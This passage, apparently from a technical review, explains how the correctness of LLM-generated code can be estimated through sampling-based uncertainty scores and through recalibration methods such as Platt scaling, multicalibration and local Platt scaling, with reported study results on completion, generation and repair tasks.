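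The difficulty is deciding when two programs agree. Ren and colleagues give the example of two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. Their text differs in little more than a `>` in place of a `<`, so common measures of text similarity rate them as nearly identical. Two correct programs may also look nothing alike.

Bouchard and colleagues ask another language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They put equivalent programs into one group and compute functional entropy from the share $P(C)$ of programs in each group $C$:

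$$\text{functional entropy} = -\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C)$$

Suppose 11 programs fall into groups of eight, two and one. The entropy is 0.76. Dividing this by the maximum, $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.68. Variable names and layout no longer affect the score, provided the judge ignores them.

An older version of this method, semantic entropy, groups answers with a model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. For over 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, that model put all 11 programs into one group. The entropy was then zero whether the code was right or wrong, and AUROC was mostly close to 0.5. Replacing that model with the functional judge raised AUROC by more than 0.30 for most models in Python and SQL. Functional entropy and two closely related scores were the best methods in 11 of the 15 pairings.

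The judge also makes mistakes, more often by splitting programs that behave alike than by merging programs that behave differently. Running the code showed that at least 93% of the groups with more than one program were consistent, so wrong merges were rare. But 10% to 18% of Python programs that behave alike ended up outside the main group, as did at most 42% to 45% of correct SQL queries. These splits make the model look less certain than it is.

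A tool can also run the programs instead of using a judge. Code-MUE runs each sampled program on generated inputs and links the programs that behave alike. Its entropy is low when the links form one dense cluster and high when they form several separate clusters. In tests on eight models and four kinds of task, including code repair and translation between programming languages, its AUROC was above 0.85 on several benchmarks.

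### Incoherence as a sign of error

Two programs that return different values for the same input can't both be right if only one answer is correct. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into an estimate that requires no reference solution and no expected outputs. They define incoherence as the probability that two independently sampled programs differ on a randomly drawn input. The error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output on such an input. Whenever two programs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

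$$\text{incoherence} \le 2 \times \text{error}$$

Suppose a model uses `>=` in 60% of its attempts at `is_adult` and `>` in the other 40%, and test ages are drawn evenly from 0 to 99. The two versions give different results only at age 18. Two attempts use different operators with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, so the incoherence is $0.48/100 = 0.0048$. Whichever operator is right, the error is at least half of that, 0.0024. Since `>=` is correct, the true error is $0.4/100 = 0.004$. If the test ages left out 18, the measured incoherence would be zero.

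Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from 16 models released by mid-2025. Incoherence flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made some error. In theory it raises no false alarms when each input has a single correct output, but tasks that allow several valid answers can trigger them.

The method misses errors that all the samples share. On MBPP tasks with zero incoherence, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. A flag also applies to the whole task, so it doesn't identify which of the ten programs is wrong.

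In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) propose an uncertainty score for the particular program a user sees. They group the sampled programs by their outputs on a shared set of inputs. For each group that behaves differently from the user's program, they multiply the group's share of the samples by the share of inputs on which the two differ, then add up the results. Crashes count as partial or full disagreement. In the `is_adult` example, the correct program, with `>=`, scores $0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.004$, and the buggy one, with `>`, scores 0.006. The buggy program has the higher score because fewer samples agree with it. If the bug had been more common than the correct code, the buggy program would have had the lower score.

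On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 for incoherence. The researchers attribute the improvement to measuring how much the programs differ, not only whether they do.

The formulas make that explanation doubtful. A second score from the same researchers, which compares every pair of groups, is exactly half the incoherence when no program crashes and both scores use the same inputs. The two would then rank tasks identically, but the second reached 0.79 to 0.83. The gap must come largely from how the experiments handled crashes, chose inputs or estimated incoherence.

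### What extra samples and test runs cost

Token entropy takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B and a single GPU, *Code Is More Than Text* measured 2.3 seconds per problem for top-5 entropy, including writing the program. Using tests the model wrote itself took 3.1 seconds, and comparing ten sampled programs took 7.1. Almost all of the extra time for the tests went into writing them, since running them took about two seconds in total for all 164 problems.

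Valentin and colleagues measured how the benefit of extra samples tapers off, using GPT-4o on the 426 MBPP tasks:

| Programs per task | Total cost | Tasks with errors that incoherence flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.87 | 0% |
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% |

Functional entropy follows the same pattern. In most settings, its AUROC with five extra samples is within 0.01 to 0.02 of its AUROC with ten. For GPT-4o in Python, ten extra programs cost about 3.6 cents per problem, and judging their equivalence added between 0.2 and 1 cent.

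Running programs can be faster than asking a judge. With GPT-4o-mini, the method of He, Sharma and David took about 5.7 seconds per task for ten programs and ten inputs, compared with 13 seconds for semantic entropy and 27 for incoherence with its default of 1,000 inputs. Using three programs and three inputs reduced the time to about 2 seconds but lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.78. The inputs were variations on the benchmark's test cases, which a developer starting a new function wouldn't have. Generating inputs without those cases lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.79.

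All of these sampling methods compare complete programs. A tool can update an entropy score after every token, but it can't run or group unfinished programs.

### Why the studies disagree

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports less encouraging results for every kind of score it tests. None of the 17 scores exceeds an AUROC of 0.70 with its four small models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Some of the scores compare several sampled programs, but none involves running them, so these results are compatible with the better ones for methods based on behaviour.

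The disagreement over the most uncertain tokens is harder to resolve. The same paper averages the lowest 10% of token probabilities in each program. On HumanEval+, passing programs scored only 0.04 to 0.06 higher than failing ones. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's failing programs scored higher than its passing ones (0.73 versus 0.60), and so did Qwen2.5-Coder's.

The formula may explain part of this, since the lowest 10% of a 200-token program is 20 tokens, four times as many as top-5 entropy uses. But the models and tasks also differ, and no experiment has separated these causes. Even with the same formula and benchmark, results varied by model: the AUROC of top-5 entropy on HumanEval ranged from 0.47 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to 0.75 for Devstral-Small. Some of that spread may be noise, because some models failed few problems. Qwen3-Coder-30B failed only nine of the 164, so its AUROC of 0.59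 depends on how those nine programs happened to rank.

Methods with similar descriptions can give very different results. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, He, Sharma and David report an AUROC of 0.61 for semantic entropy, while Bouchard and colleagues report 0.86 for functional entropy. Both methods use a language model as judge, and GPT-4o-mini solved about half of the problems in both experiments. However, the first experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.6 and the second used 1.0, and higher temperatures generally expose more disagreement between samples. The judges may also have applied different standards, because Bouchard and colleagues asked theirs specifically about outputs.

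These differences matter when a tool uses a score to choose which programs to accept. On MBPP+, accepting only the quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs with the highest average token probability raised the pass rate from 66% to 80%. But on BigCodeBench, none of the most confident tenth of the same model's programs passed.

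## Recalibrating confidence in code completion and function writing

Recalibration turns a raw score, such as an average token probability or an entropy, into a probability of correctness by comparing past scores with past outcomes.

### Fitting a curve to past outcomes

Recalibration starts with a collection of outputs from one model on one kind of task. The researcher records each output's raw score and runs the tests to label it as a pass or a fail. They then fit a curve to some of the outputs and measure its ECE and skill score on the rest, because a curve can fit chance patterns in its own data and look better there than it is. When data are scarce, they can divide the outputs into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

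When a model writes several programs for the same problem, dividing them between the fitting and test data would mean testing the recalibration curve on problems already used to fit it. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) therefore keeps all programs for a problem in the same part of the split, including translations into other programming languages.

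Platt scaling is the most common curve. It works on the log-odds of the raw score $p$, which are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\cdot\,\text{log-odds}(p)\, +\, b)}}$$

The slope $a$ spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and the intercept $b$ shifts them all up or down. Fitting finds the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the curve gave to the actual outcome. Pre-training uses the same kind of loss, but with the next token as the outcome instead of whether the code passed.

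Suppose the fit gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.2.

| Raw score | Log-odds | After subtracting 2.2 | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −1.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −2.20 | 0.10 |

A raw score of 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the code. Subtracting 2.2 from the log-odds divides the odds by 9, to about 1.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.53. The parameters are invented, but a correction of this size is realistic, because completions with an average token probability above 90% passed only 52% of the time in the experiment by Spiess and colleagues.

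The input varies slightly between studies. Spiess and colleagues and Campos and colleagues use the logarithm of the raw probability instead of its log-odds. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average logit of the tokens the model generated. On multiple-choice questions, its curve cut a Llama model's ECE from 0.19 to 0.09 on the half of the data used for fitting and from 0.18 to 0.09 on the other half, so the correction carried over to new questions of the same kind.

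### Choosing a curve

Other methods give the curve less freedom than Platt scaling, or more.

| Method | What it fits | Free parameters | Data and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number that divides the log-odds | 1 | Needs little data, but can't move a score across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | 2 | Needs dozens to hundreds of outputs, and assumes an S-shaped curve |
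| Histogram binning | The observed pass rate in each bin of scores | One per bin | Needs enough outputs in every bin |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | As many steps as the data suggest | Needs about 1,000 outputs or more, and overfits with far fewer |

Temperature scaling works poorly for code that usually fails. If a third of the outputs pass and all the raw scores are around 0.8, it can only lower every score towards 0.5, which is still 17 percentage points too high.

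*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared the four methods on the confidence that small language models state when answering factual questions. In one test with Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE was 0.57 before rescaling, 0.30 after temperature scaling and 0.01 after Platt scaling. Platt scaling had the lowest ECE in three of four tests. But the comparison gives only ECE, so some of the low values may come from bucket collapse.

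Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, so with little data it also fits the noise. The documentation in Debian's copy of *calibration.py*, a file from the Python library scikit-learn, advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 outputs and recommends Platt scaling instead. Spiess and colleagues chose Platt scaling because some of their tasks had only a few hundred examples.

More data does not necessarily favour the flexible methods. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments on models that classify images or table rows. For yes-or-no predictions, Platt scaling on the log-odds was among the three best methods on average. Methods that sort scores into bins did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, because they assign the same probability to everything in a bin.

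The benchmark includes no language models, and the difference between Platt scaling and histogram binning seems smaller for generated code. Campos and colleagues tried both methods in eight pairings of model and benchmark, and the methods' skill scores were within 0.02 of each other in seven.

### What happens to a score with no signal

Suppose a model's programs pass a third of the time, whatever their score. The best-fitting slope is then close to zero, so the raw score has almost no effect and the intercept determines the probability. The best intercept is $\ln(0.33/0.67) \approx -0.7$, which gives every program a probability of about 0.33. This result, called bucket collapse, has an ECE close to zero but no skill.

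*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports that CodeLlama solved under 7% of the BigCodeBench tasks, with an average token probability of about 0.95. Its raw Brier score was a very poor 0.856. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.061, but always predicting the base rate also gives 0.061, so the skill score was only 0.001.

In the same experiment, the least certain tokens of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder on BigCodeBench unexpectedly had higher probabilities in failing programs than in passing ones. When these probabilities were used as the confidence score, Platt scaling reached a skill of about 0.02 for both models, while isotonic regression stayed at zero. This is probably because a Platt curve can slope downward, giving lower confidence to higher scores. Isotonic regression normally allows only rising curves.

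Collapse also affects isotonic regression. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied models that classify existing code as defective or sound. With one entropy-based score, isotonic regression cut CodeBERT's ECE from 72% to 0.1%, but that score remained much worse than others at identifying predictions to reject.

### Line completion and function writing

Spiess and colleagues carried out the founding study of calibration for generated code in 2024. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, models that have long been superseded. For line completion, they took 1,988 functions from popular open-source Python projects and asked each model to fill in a line. Tests covered every line of these functions, so the researchers could check whether the project still worked. For function writing, they used the 164 problems in HumanEval and 880 from MBPP. (The study also covered program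 repair, where rescaling added little skill.)

About a third of the completed lines passed. Pass rates for whole functions ranged from 23% for CodeGen2 on HumanEval to 72% for GPT-3.5 on MBPP. The table shows the skill score before and after Platt scaling for two of the confidence measures, the average token probability and the product of all token probabilities.

| Task and score | GPT-3.5 | Codex | CodeGen2 |
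|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, average | −0.87 → 0.08 | −1.07 → 0.09 | −1.16 → 0.07 |
| Lines, product | −0.03 → 0.07 | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.02 → 0.08 |
| HumanEval, average | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.38 → 0.14 | −2.39 → 0.03 |
| HumanEval, product | −1.70 → 0.15 | −0.77 → 0.11 | −0.30 → 0.00 |
| MBPP, average | −0.09 → 0.00 | −0.03 → 0.12 | −1.80 → 0.00 |
| MBPP, product | −2.50 → 0.07 | −1.52 → 0.06 | −0.41 → 0.00 |

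Every raw score did worse than always predicting the base rate. The average token probability was far too high for lines, most of which failed. The product of the token probabilities was about right for lines but much too low for functions, which have many more tokens. For GPT-3.5 on MBPP, the product had an expected calibration error of 0.71 and the pass rate was 72%, so the product must have been close to zero for nearly every function.

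Rescaling corrected the size of the confidence scores, and the rescaled scores had modest skill. For line completion, all six skill scores are above 0.05, the minimum that the German weather service asks of a forecast. For function writing, skill depends on the model, and CodeGen2's confidence scores have almost none on either benchmark.

The definition of correctness affected the results more than the choice of confidence score. When Spiess and colleagues counted a line as correct only if it matched the original exactly, rather than if it passed the tests, the rescaled skill score for the product of token probabilities rose from 0.07–0.09 to 0.38–0.43. Token probabilities are much better at predicting whether the model has reproduced what a programmer wrote than whether the line works. Roughly half of GPT-3.5's passing lines differed from the original.

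The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether its own completed line was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. This score had no skill on lines after rescaling. Adding five randomly chosen earlier completions and their outcomes to the question didn't help. Adding the five most similar ones raised the skill score to 0.08 before rescaling and 0.15 after, the study's best result for lines judged by their tests. A code editor could collect such examples by logging its suggestions and their test results.

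Small models released since then have not done better. On MBPP+, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested four token scores on its four models, using both Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and the highest skill score was 0.04.

### Reusing a curve on another task

Rescaling has to be fitted to labelled outputs. In repeated random draws from their data, Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 labelled outputs for rescaling to produce a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and results kept improving into the hundreds of outputs. A team starting on a new kind of task might hope to avoid this labelling by reusing a curve fitted to an earlier one.

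Spiess and colleagues found that a calibration curve fitted on one task could be reused on a similar one. When they fitted a curve to GPT-3.5's "True" probabilities on HumanEval and applied it to MBPP, and vice versa, the average skill score dropped only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they applied a curve fitted to the product scores of completed lines to whole functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

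Length probably explains much of that failure. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.60 for ten tokens and 0.006 for a hundred. A curve fitted to lines maps a product of 0.006 to a very low chance of being correct. But that product is normal for a function, and GPT-3.5's functions passed about twice as often as its lines.

Further training changes the token probabilities, so a team needs fresh labels for each new model version as well as each kind of task.

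### Why rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged

A strictly increasing curve changes the scores but not their order, as in the earlier example with ten predictions, so the AUROC stays the same.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured how accurate a classifier's remaining predictions were as they rejected more of the uncertain ones. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of an entropy score from 13% to about 2%, but the accuracy of the remaining predictions, averaged over all rejection rates, stayed near 75%.

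Some recalibration methods, including isotonic regression and histogram binning, lose part of the ranking because they give the same probability to many outputs that the raw score had ranked differently. Berta and colleagues point out that a recalibration curve can preserve or reduce a score's ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones, but never improve it.

Rescaling changes which programs a fixed threshold accepts. With the invented curve above, a tool that accepts everything over 0.8 would accept the program with a raw score of 0.91 before rescaling and reject it afterwards. A program needs a raw score of 0.973 to reach a rescaled score of 0.8.

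Recalibration also makes scores from different models comparable. A score of 0.9 from one model may mean the same chance of being correct as 0.6 from another, and fitting a curve for each model puts both on the same scale. Hao and colleagues use this to decide when to call a large model. A small model answers first, and the large model takes over only when the small model's confidence falls in a range where the large model did clearly better on earlier examples. They applied the method to MBPP and BigCodeBench as well as to questions and images.

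### Different corrections for different kinds of code

A single recalibration curve can match the average pass rate and still be wrong for every kind of program. Suppose half of a model's programs are short and pass 80% of the time, and the other half are long and pass 40% of the time. If they all get a raw score of 0.9, a fitted curve maps that score to 0.6, the overall pass rate, and the ECE is zero. But 0.6 is 20 points too low for the short programs and 20 points too high for the long ones.

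*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) makes the same objection to ordinary Platt scaling, which assumes that errors are uniform across a task. A tool that accounted for each program's length could assign a confidence of 0.8 or 0.4, which would raise the skill score from 0 to 0.17. Accounting for length would also change the ranking, because the correction would depend on more than the raw score.

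Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within each of several groups, which may overlap. A long Rust program, for example, belongs to the group of long programs and to the group of Rust programs. Campos and colleagues grouped programs by length, language and complexity, all of which a tool can work out cheaply once the code exists. They compared four methods:

- **LINR** adds a fixed correction for each group to the raw score. If the corrections were −0.3 for Rust and −0.1 for long programs, a long Rust program with a raw score of 0.9 would get 0.5. Linear regression chooses the corrections.
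- **LOGR** does the same with logistic regression. Both regressions aim to make the average confidence match the pass rate in each group, but the confidence can still be wrong for high or low scores within a group.
- **IGHB** divides the scores into 20 bins and looks for the combination of group and bin that contributes most to the error, such as Rust programs scored around 0.9. It shifts those scores to match their pass rate and repeats the search. Some combinations contain few programs, so it overfits easily.
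- **IGLB** uses wide, overlapping ranges, such as all Rust programs scored above 0.6, and fits a small Platt-like curve to each range it corrects. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves.

The researchers had three open models write ten programs per problem. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which contains Python competition tasks, and from MultiPL-E and McEval, which cover many programming languages. The raw score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output, including any reasoning. The table gives skill scores. (The researchers left out DeepSeek-R1-Distill on LiveCodeBench because they couldn't extract its code reliably.)

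| Benchmark and model | Raw | Platt | LINR | LOGR | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3 Coder | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −1.86 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.75 | 0.15 |
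| McEval, Qwen3 Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| McEval, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

LINR and IGLB beat Platt scaling in all eight rows, by about 0.2 on average. The other two methods usually did worse than Platt scaling, LOGR in six rows and IGHB in seven. LOGR was still among the most accurate methods at predicting whether programs would pass or fail with a 50% cut-off, so its weakness is in how far above or below 50% its probabilities fall, rather than on which side.

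The benefit was largest for groups that a single curve fits poorly. For Qwen3 Coder's Rust programs on McEval, the typical gap between confidence and pass rate was 75 percentage points before rescaling, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 after IGLB (the square roots of average squared gaps of 0.556, 0.250 and 0.036). For the most complex programs, it was 22 points with Platt scaling and 8 with IGLB. For Lua programs, IGLB did no better than Platt scaling. Of the three ways of grouping programs, language helped most on its own and complexity least, but using all three together worked best.

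The increase from 0.19 to 0.76 for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench calls for caution. Campos and colleagues note that this model failed mostly by producing no executable code. When it did produce code, 91% of its programs were correct. Grouping by code length may therefore have helped mainly by identifying missing programs, which a tool can detect without calibration.

Qwen3 Coder gives a fairer test because the researchers also analysed its results after excluding outputs that contained no code. IGLB still reached a skill score of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for histogram binning without groups.

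That analysis also compared three versions of the raw score:

| Tokens included in the score | Histogram binning (no groups) | LINR | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Code only | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Last 40 tokens | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Without groups, the score worked best when it covered the whole output, so the text around the code is useful evidence too. With groups, it hardly mattered which part of the output the score covered. The last 40 tokens alone had almost no predictive skill, yet LINR reached a skill of 0.39 when it combined them with groups. Most of that skill must come from the groups, which here amount to the length and difficulty of the task. A forecaster who ignored the token probabilities and used the pass rate for similar tasks might do nearly as well.

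### Tasks that span a whole repository

Most recalibration experiments use short, self-contained problems. Changes to a real project often involve several files, and raw confidence is less reliable there. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* found that calibration got worse when models moved from self-contained tasks to code inside a repository, and attributed this to dependencies between files. A recalibration curve fitted on self-contained tasks would probably leave a model overconfident on repository code.

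*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured overconfidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. After an attempt at each task, an AI agent inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model family | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |
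| Gemini | 77% | 22% |

These are probabilities the agents stated, not token probabilities, but the same curves apply to them. If every estimate equalled its model's average, the correction would have to divide the odds by about 5 for GPT, 4 for Claude and 12 for Gemini, so one shared curve would not suit all three.

Lowering the estimates would not separate successful attempts from failed ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher. Gemini's estimates before it started work averaged 0.99, so they hardly differed between tasks. A curve fitted to estimates like these would give every task a probability close to the base rate.

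## Recalibrating confidence in program repair and code revision

When a language model repairs a program, most of its output copies code that was already there. Copied tokens are easy to predict, so they have high probabilities whether or not the repair works. Correctness depends on the few tokens the model changes.

### Early results on one-line repairs

Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Codex the location of faulty Java code and asked them to rewrite it. They took 120 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with tests, and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J, which has no tests. A ManySStuBs4J repair counted as correct only if it matched the original fix exactly. The table shows skill scores before and after Platt scaling.

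| Bugs and score | GPT-3.5 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J, average token probability | −3.39 → −0.03 | −2.68 → −0.02 |
| Defects4J, product | −0.63 → −0.05 | −0.39 → −0.01 |
| ManySStuBs4J, average token probability | −2.94 → 0.02 | −1.90 → 0.05 |
| ManySStuBs4J, product | −0.50 → 0.03 | 0.00 → 0.05 |

GPT-3.5 fixed 19% of the Defects4J bugs, but its average token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73, which implies an average confidence of about 0.92. Rescaling removed this overconfidence but left the probabilities with almost no skill. Asking GPT-3.5 whether its repair was correct gave a skill of 0.05 on Defects4J without rescaling, but further analysis did not show that any confidence score was well calibrated.

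A third model, CodeGen2, fixed none of the Defects4J bugs and often repeated the faulty line. An exact copy of a bug can have a high probability at every token, so no formula based on token probabilities can reliably catch it.

Other failures may be detectable in the edit itself, where the changed tokens can have low probabilities. The low probabilities hardly affect the average because so many other tokens are copied, but they do lower the minimum.

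### Fourteen models on three kinds of revision

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, tests whether scores that focus on such tokens work better. The researchers used 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each model revised each code snippet in one attempt, using greedy decoding. The table shows the range of success rates across the models.

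| Task | Test examples | Exact match | Edit progress | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 777 | 14–41% | 35–67% | not available |
| Fix a security vulnerability | 1,041 | 4–12% | 16–31% | 40–73% |
| Carry out a review comment | 900 | 17–52% | 35–72% | not available |

The bugs and vulnerabilities come from JavaScript and TypeScript projects, and the prompt included the rule that the code violated. The review comments come from projects in nine languages. Because the models might have seen these reviews in training, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rename and reorder parts of the code and reword the comments.

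Edit progress measures how much closer the revision is to the reference than the original code was:

$$\text{edit progress} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance from revision to reference}}{\text{edit distance from original to reference}}$$

A revision counts as correct if its edit progress is positive. This is more lenient than exact match, but it can still reject a working repair. If the original is `return age > 18` and the reference is `return age >= 18`, the original is one edit away from the reference. The equally valid `return age > 17` is two edits away, so its edit progress is −1. A revision that makes one of two necessary changes also counts as correct, even if the code still fails.

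A repair gets the label "checks passed" when a static analyser, which examines code without running it, raises neither the original alarm nor a new one. This label covers only vulnerabilities because the analyser no longer supported the rules for the other bugs. None of the three labels involves running tests.

### Scores that focus on the edit

Lin and colleagues compared two scores that cover the whole output, the average token probability and the geometric mean, with three that focus on its least certain tokens. The simplest of these three is the minimum token probability. Another is the average of the $K$ lowest probabilities. To choose $K$ for each output, they sorted the tokens from least to most probable and found where the rising curve levels off.

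The last score, attention-weighted uncertainty, tries to ignore uncertain tokens that have little influence on the rest of the code. When a language model computes a new token, its attention mechanism gives different weights to the earlier tokens. The score uses these weights to rank each token $t$ by

$$(1 + \text{attention from later tokens}) \times (1 - p_t)$$

It then averages the probabilities of the $K$ highest-ranked tokens. Suppose a variable name has a probability of 0.5 and receives 0.2 units of attention, while an operator has a probability of 0.6 and receives 0.8. The name's ranking value is $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.60$ and the operator's is $1.8 \times 0.4 = 0.72$. With $K = 1$, the score is therefore the operator's probability, 0.6.

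In practice, the weighting gave results close to those of the lowest-$K$ score. One possible reason is that a harmless choice of variable name can also attract attention, since later code refers back to it.

The minimum token probability worked best overall. On bug fixes, with correctness judged by exact match, its distributions for correct and incorrect revisions were 0.13 to 0.26 apart. For most models, the distributions of whole-output scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 apart. After ordinary Platt scaling, with one curve per task, confidences based on the average token probability all fell into a single bin in 41 of the 84 combinations of model, task and label, compared with two for the minimum.

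But the minimum did not always rank revisions better. On review comments, the whole-output scores had the strongest rank correlation with exact match, at 0.32 to 0.49, compared with 0.25 to 0.48 for the three focused scores. Lin and colleagues think this is because review comments are open-ended. A token can have a low probability because several edits would be acceptable.

The minimum still came out ahead after rescaling on this task, but some of its advantage may come from its wider range rather than from better information about correctness. The researchers applied Platt scaling to the raw probability and penalised steep slopes, which puts scores with a narrow range at a disadvantage. Suppose a model's average token probability is 0.97 for revisions with a 20% chance of being correct and 0.99 for those with an 80% chance. Separating them requires a slope of about 139, which such a penalty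 discourages. With the log-odds of the same scores as input, a slope of about 2.5 would be enough.

### Local Platt scaling

As with the short and long programs in the earlier example, a single curve can match the average success rate and still be wrong for each kind of revision. Campos and colleagues dealt with this by using groups defined in advance. Lin and colleagues instead let an algorithm find the groups, in a method they call local Platt scaling:

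1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the input and the revision into a long list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar numbers. A second algorithm compresses the list to 20 numbers, and the raw confidence score is added to them.
2. **Cluster.** A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of training examples and labels isolated examples as outliers. It usually found between three and 13 clusters, depending on the task and model.
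3. **Fit.** Each cluster gets its own Platt curve, fitted to the examples in that cluster.
4. **Apply.** A new revision joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour and gets a confidence from that cluster's curve. If it is an outlier, the method falls back on either the single curve for the whole task or the raw score.

The next table shows results for the minimum token probability, averaged over the models. Results before the arrow use one curve, and those after it use local curves. Bin coverage is the number of ten equal confidence bins that contain at least one revision. Lin and colleagues do not report skill scores, but their Brier scores and success rates are enough to estimate them.

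| Task and label | ECE | Brier score | Bin coverage | Estimated skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| Bugs, edit progress | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 7.4 → 7.9 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 4.7 → 4.9 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Vulnerabilities, checks passed | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
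| Reviews, exact match | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 5.4 → 7.8 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Reviews, edit progress | 0.19 → 0.10 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 5.7 → 7.4 | 0.01 → 0.09 |

(For "checks passed", the ECE, Brier score and skill before the arrow leave out the two models whose scores collapsed.)

On bugs, the minimum token probability has far more skill than Spiess and colleagues found with averages and products of token probabilities, although the comparison is indirect because the models, bugs and labels differ. Skill is lowest for "checks passed", the only label that does not compare the revision with a reference. The score therefore predicts whether a model will reproduce a known fix better than it predicts whether the model's revision will satisfy the analyser.

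### Why local curves help most with code review

Local curves nearly halved the ECE for edit progress on reviews but changed it little on bugs. Lin and colleagues explain that the bugs and vulnerabilities break a fixed set of rules, so new examples resemble the ones used for fitting, while review comments can ask for almost anything. The review test examples also differed visibly from the training examples in a plot of the embeddings.

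A simpler difference between the two sets of reviews, the model's success rate, may explain much of the gain. CodeLlama-70B matched the reference in 52% of the test reviews, but its rescaled whole-output scores reached only about 0.24, so the curve must have been fitted to reviews on which the model succeeded much less often. The intercept from that fit makes every later confidence score too low.

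Results with temperature scaling, which has no intercept, support this explanation. For CodeLlama-70B's exact matches on reviews, temperature scaling gave the minimum token probability an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.21. Local Platt scaling gave 0.10 and 0.22, and a single Platt curve gave 0.21 and 0.25. The clusters can still help, though. For Qwen2.5-72B, local Platt scaling had a better Brier score than temperature scaling (0.21 versus 0.24), despite a higher ECE (0.12 versus 0.09). Refitting only the intercept on newly labelled reviews would be an easy alternative to try first.

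The local results are also somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues report the best cluster settings they found. For two of the strongest models, they came close to the best result when they chose settings using only 20% to 40% of the review test set, or 180 to 360 labelled reviews.

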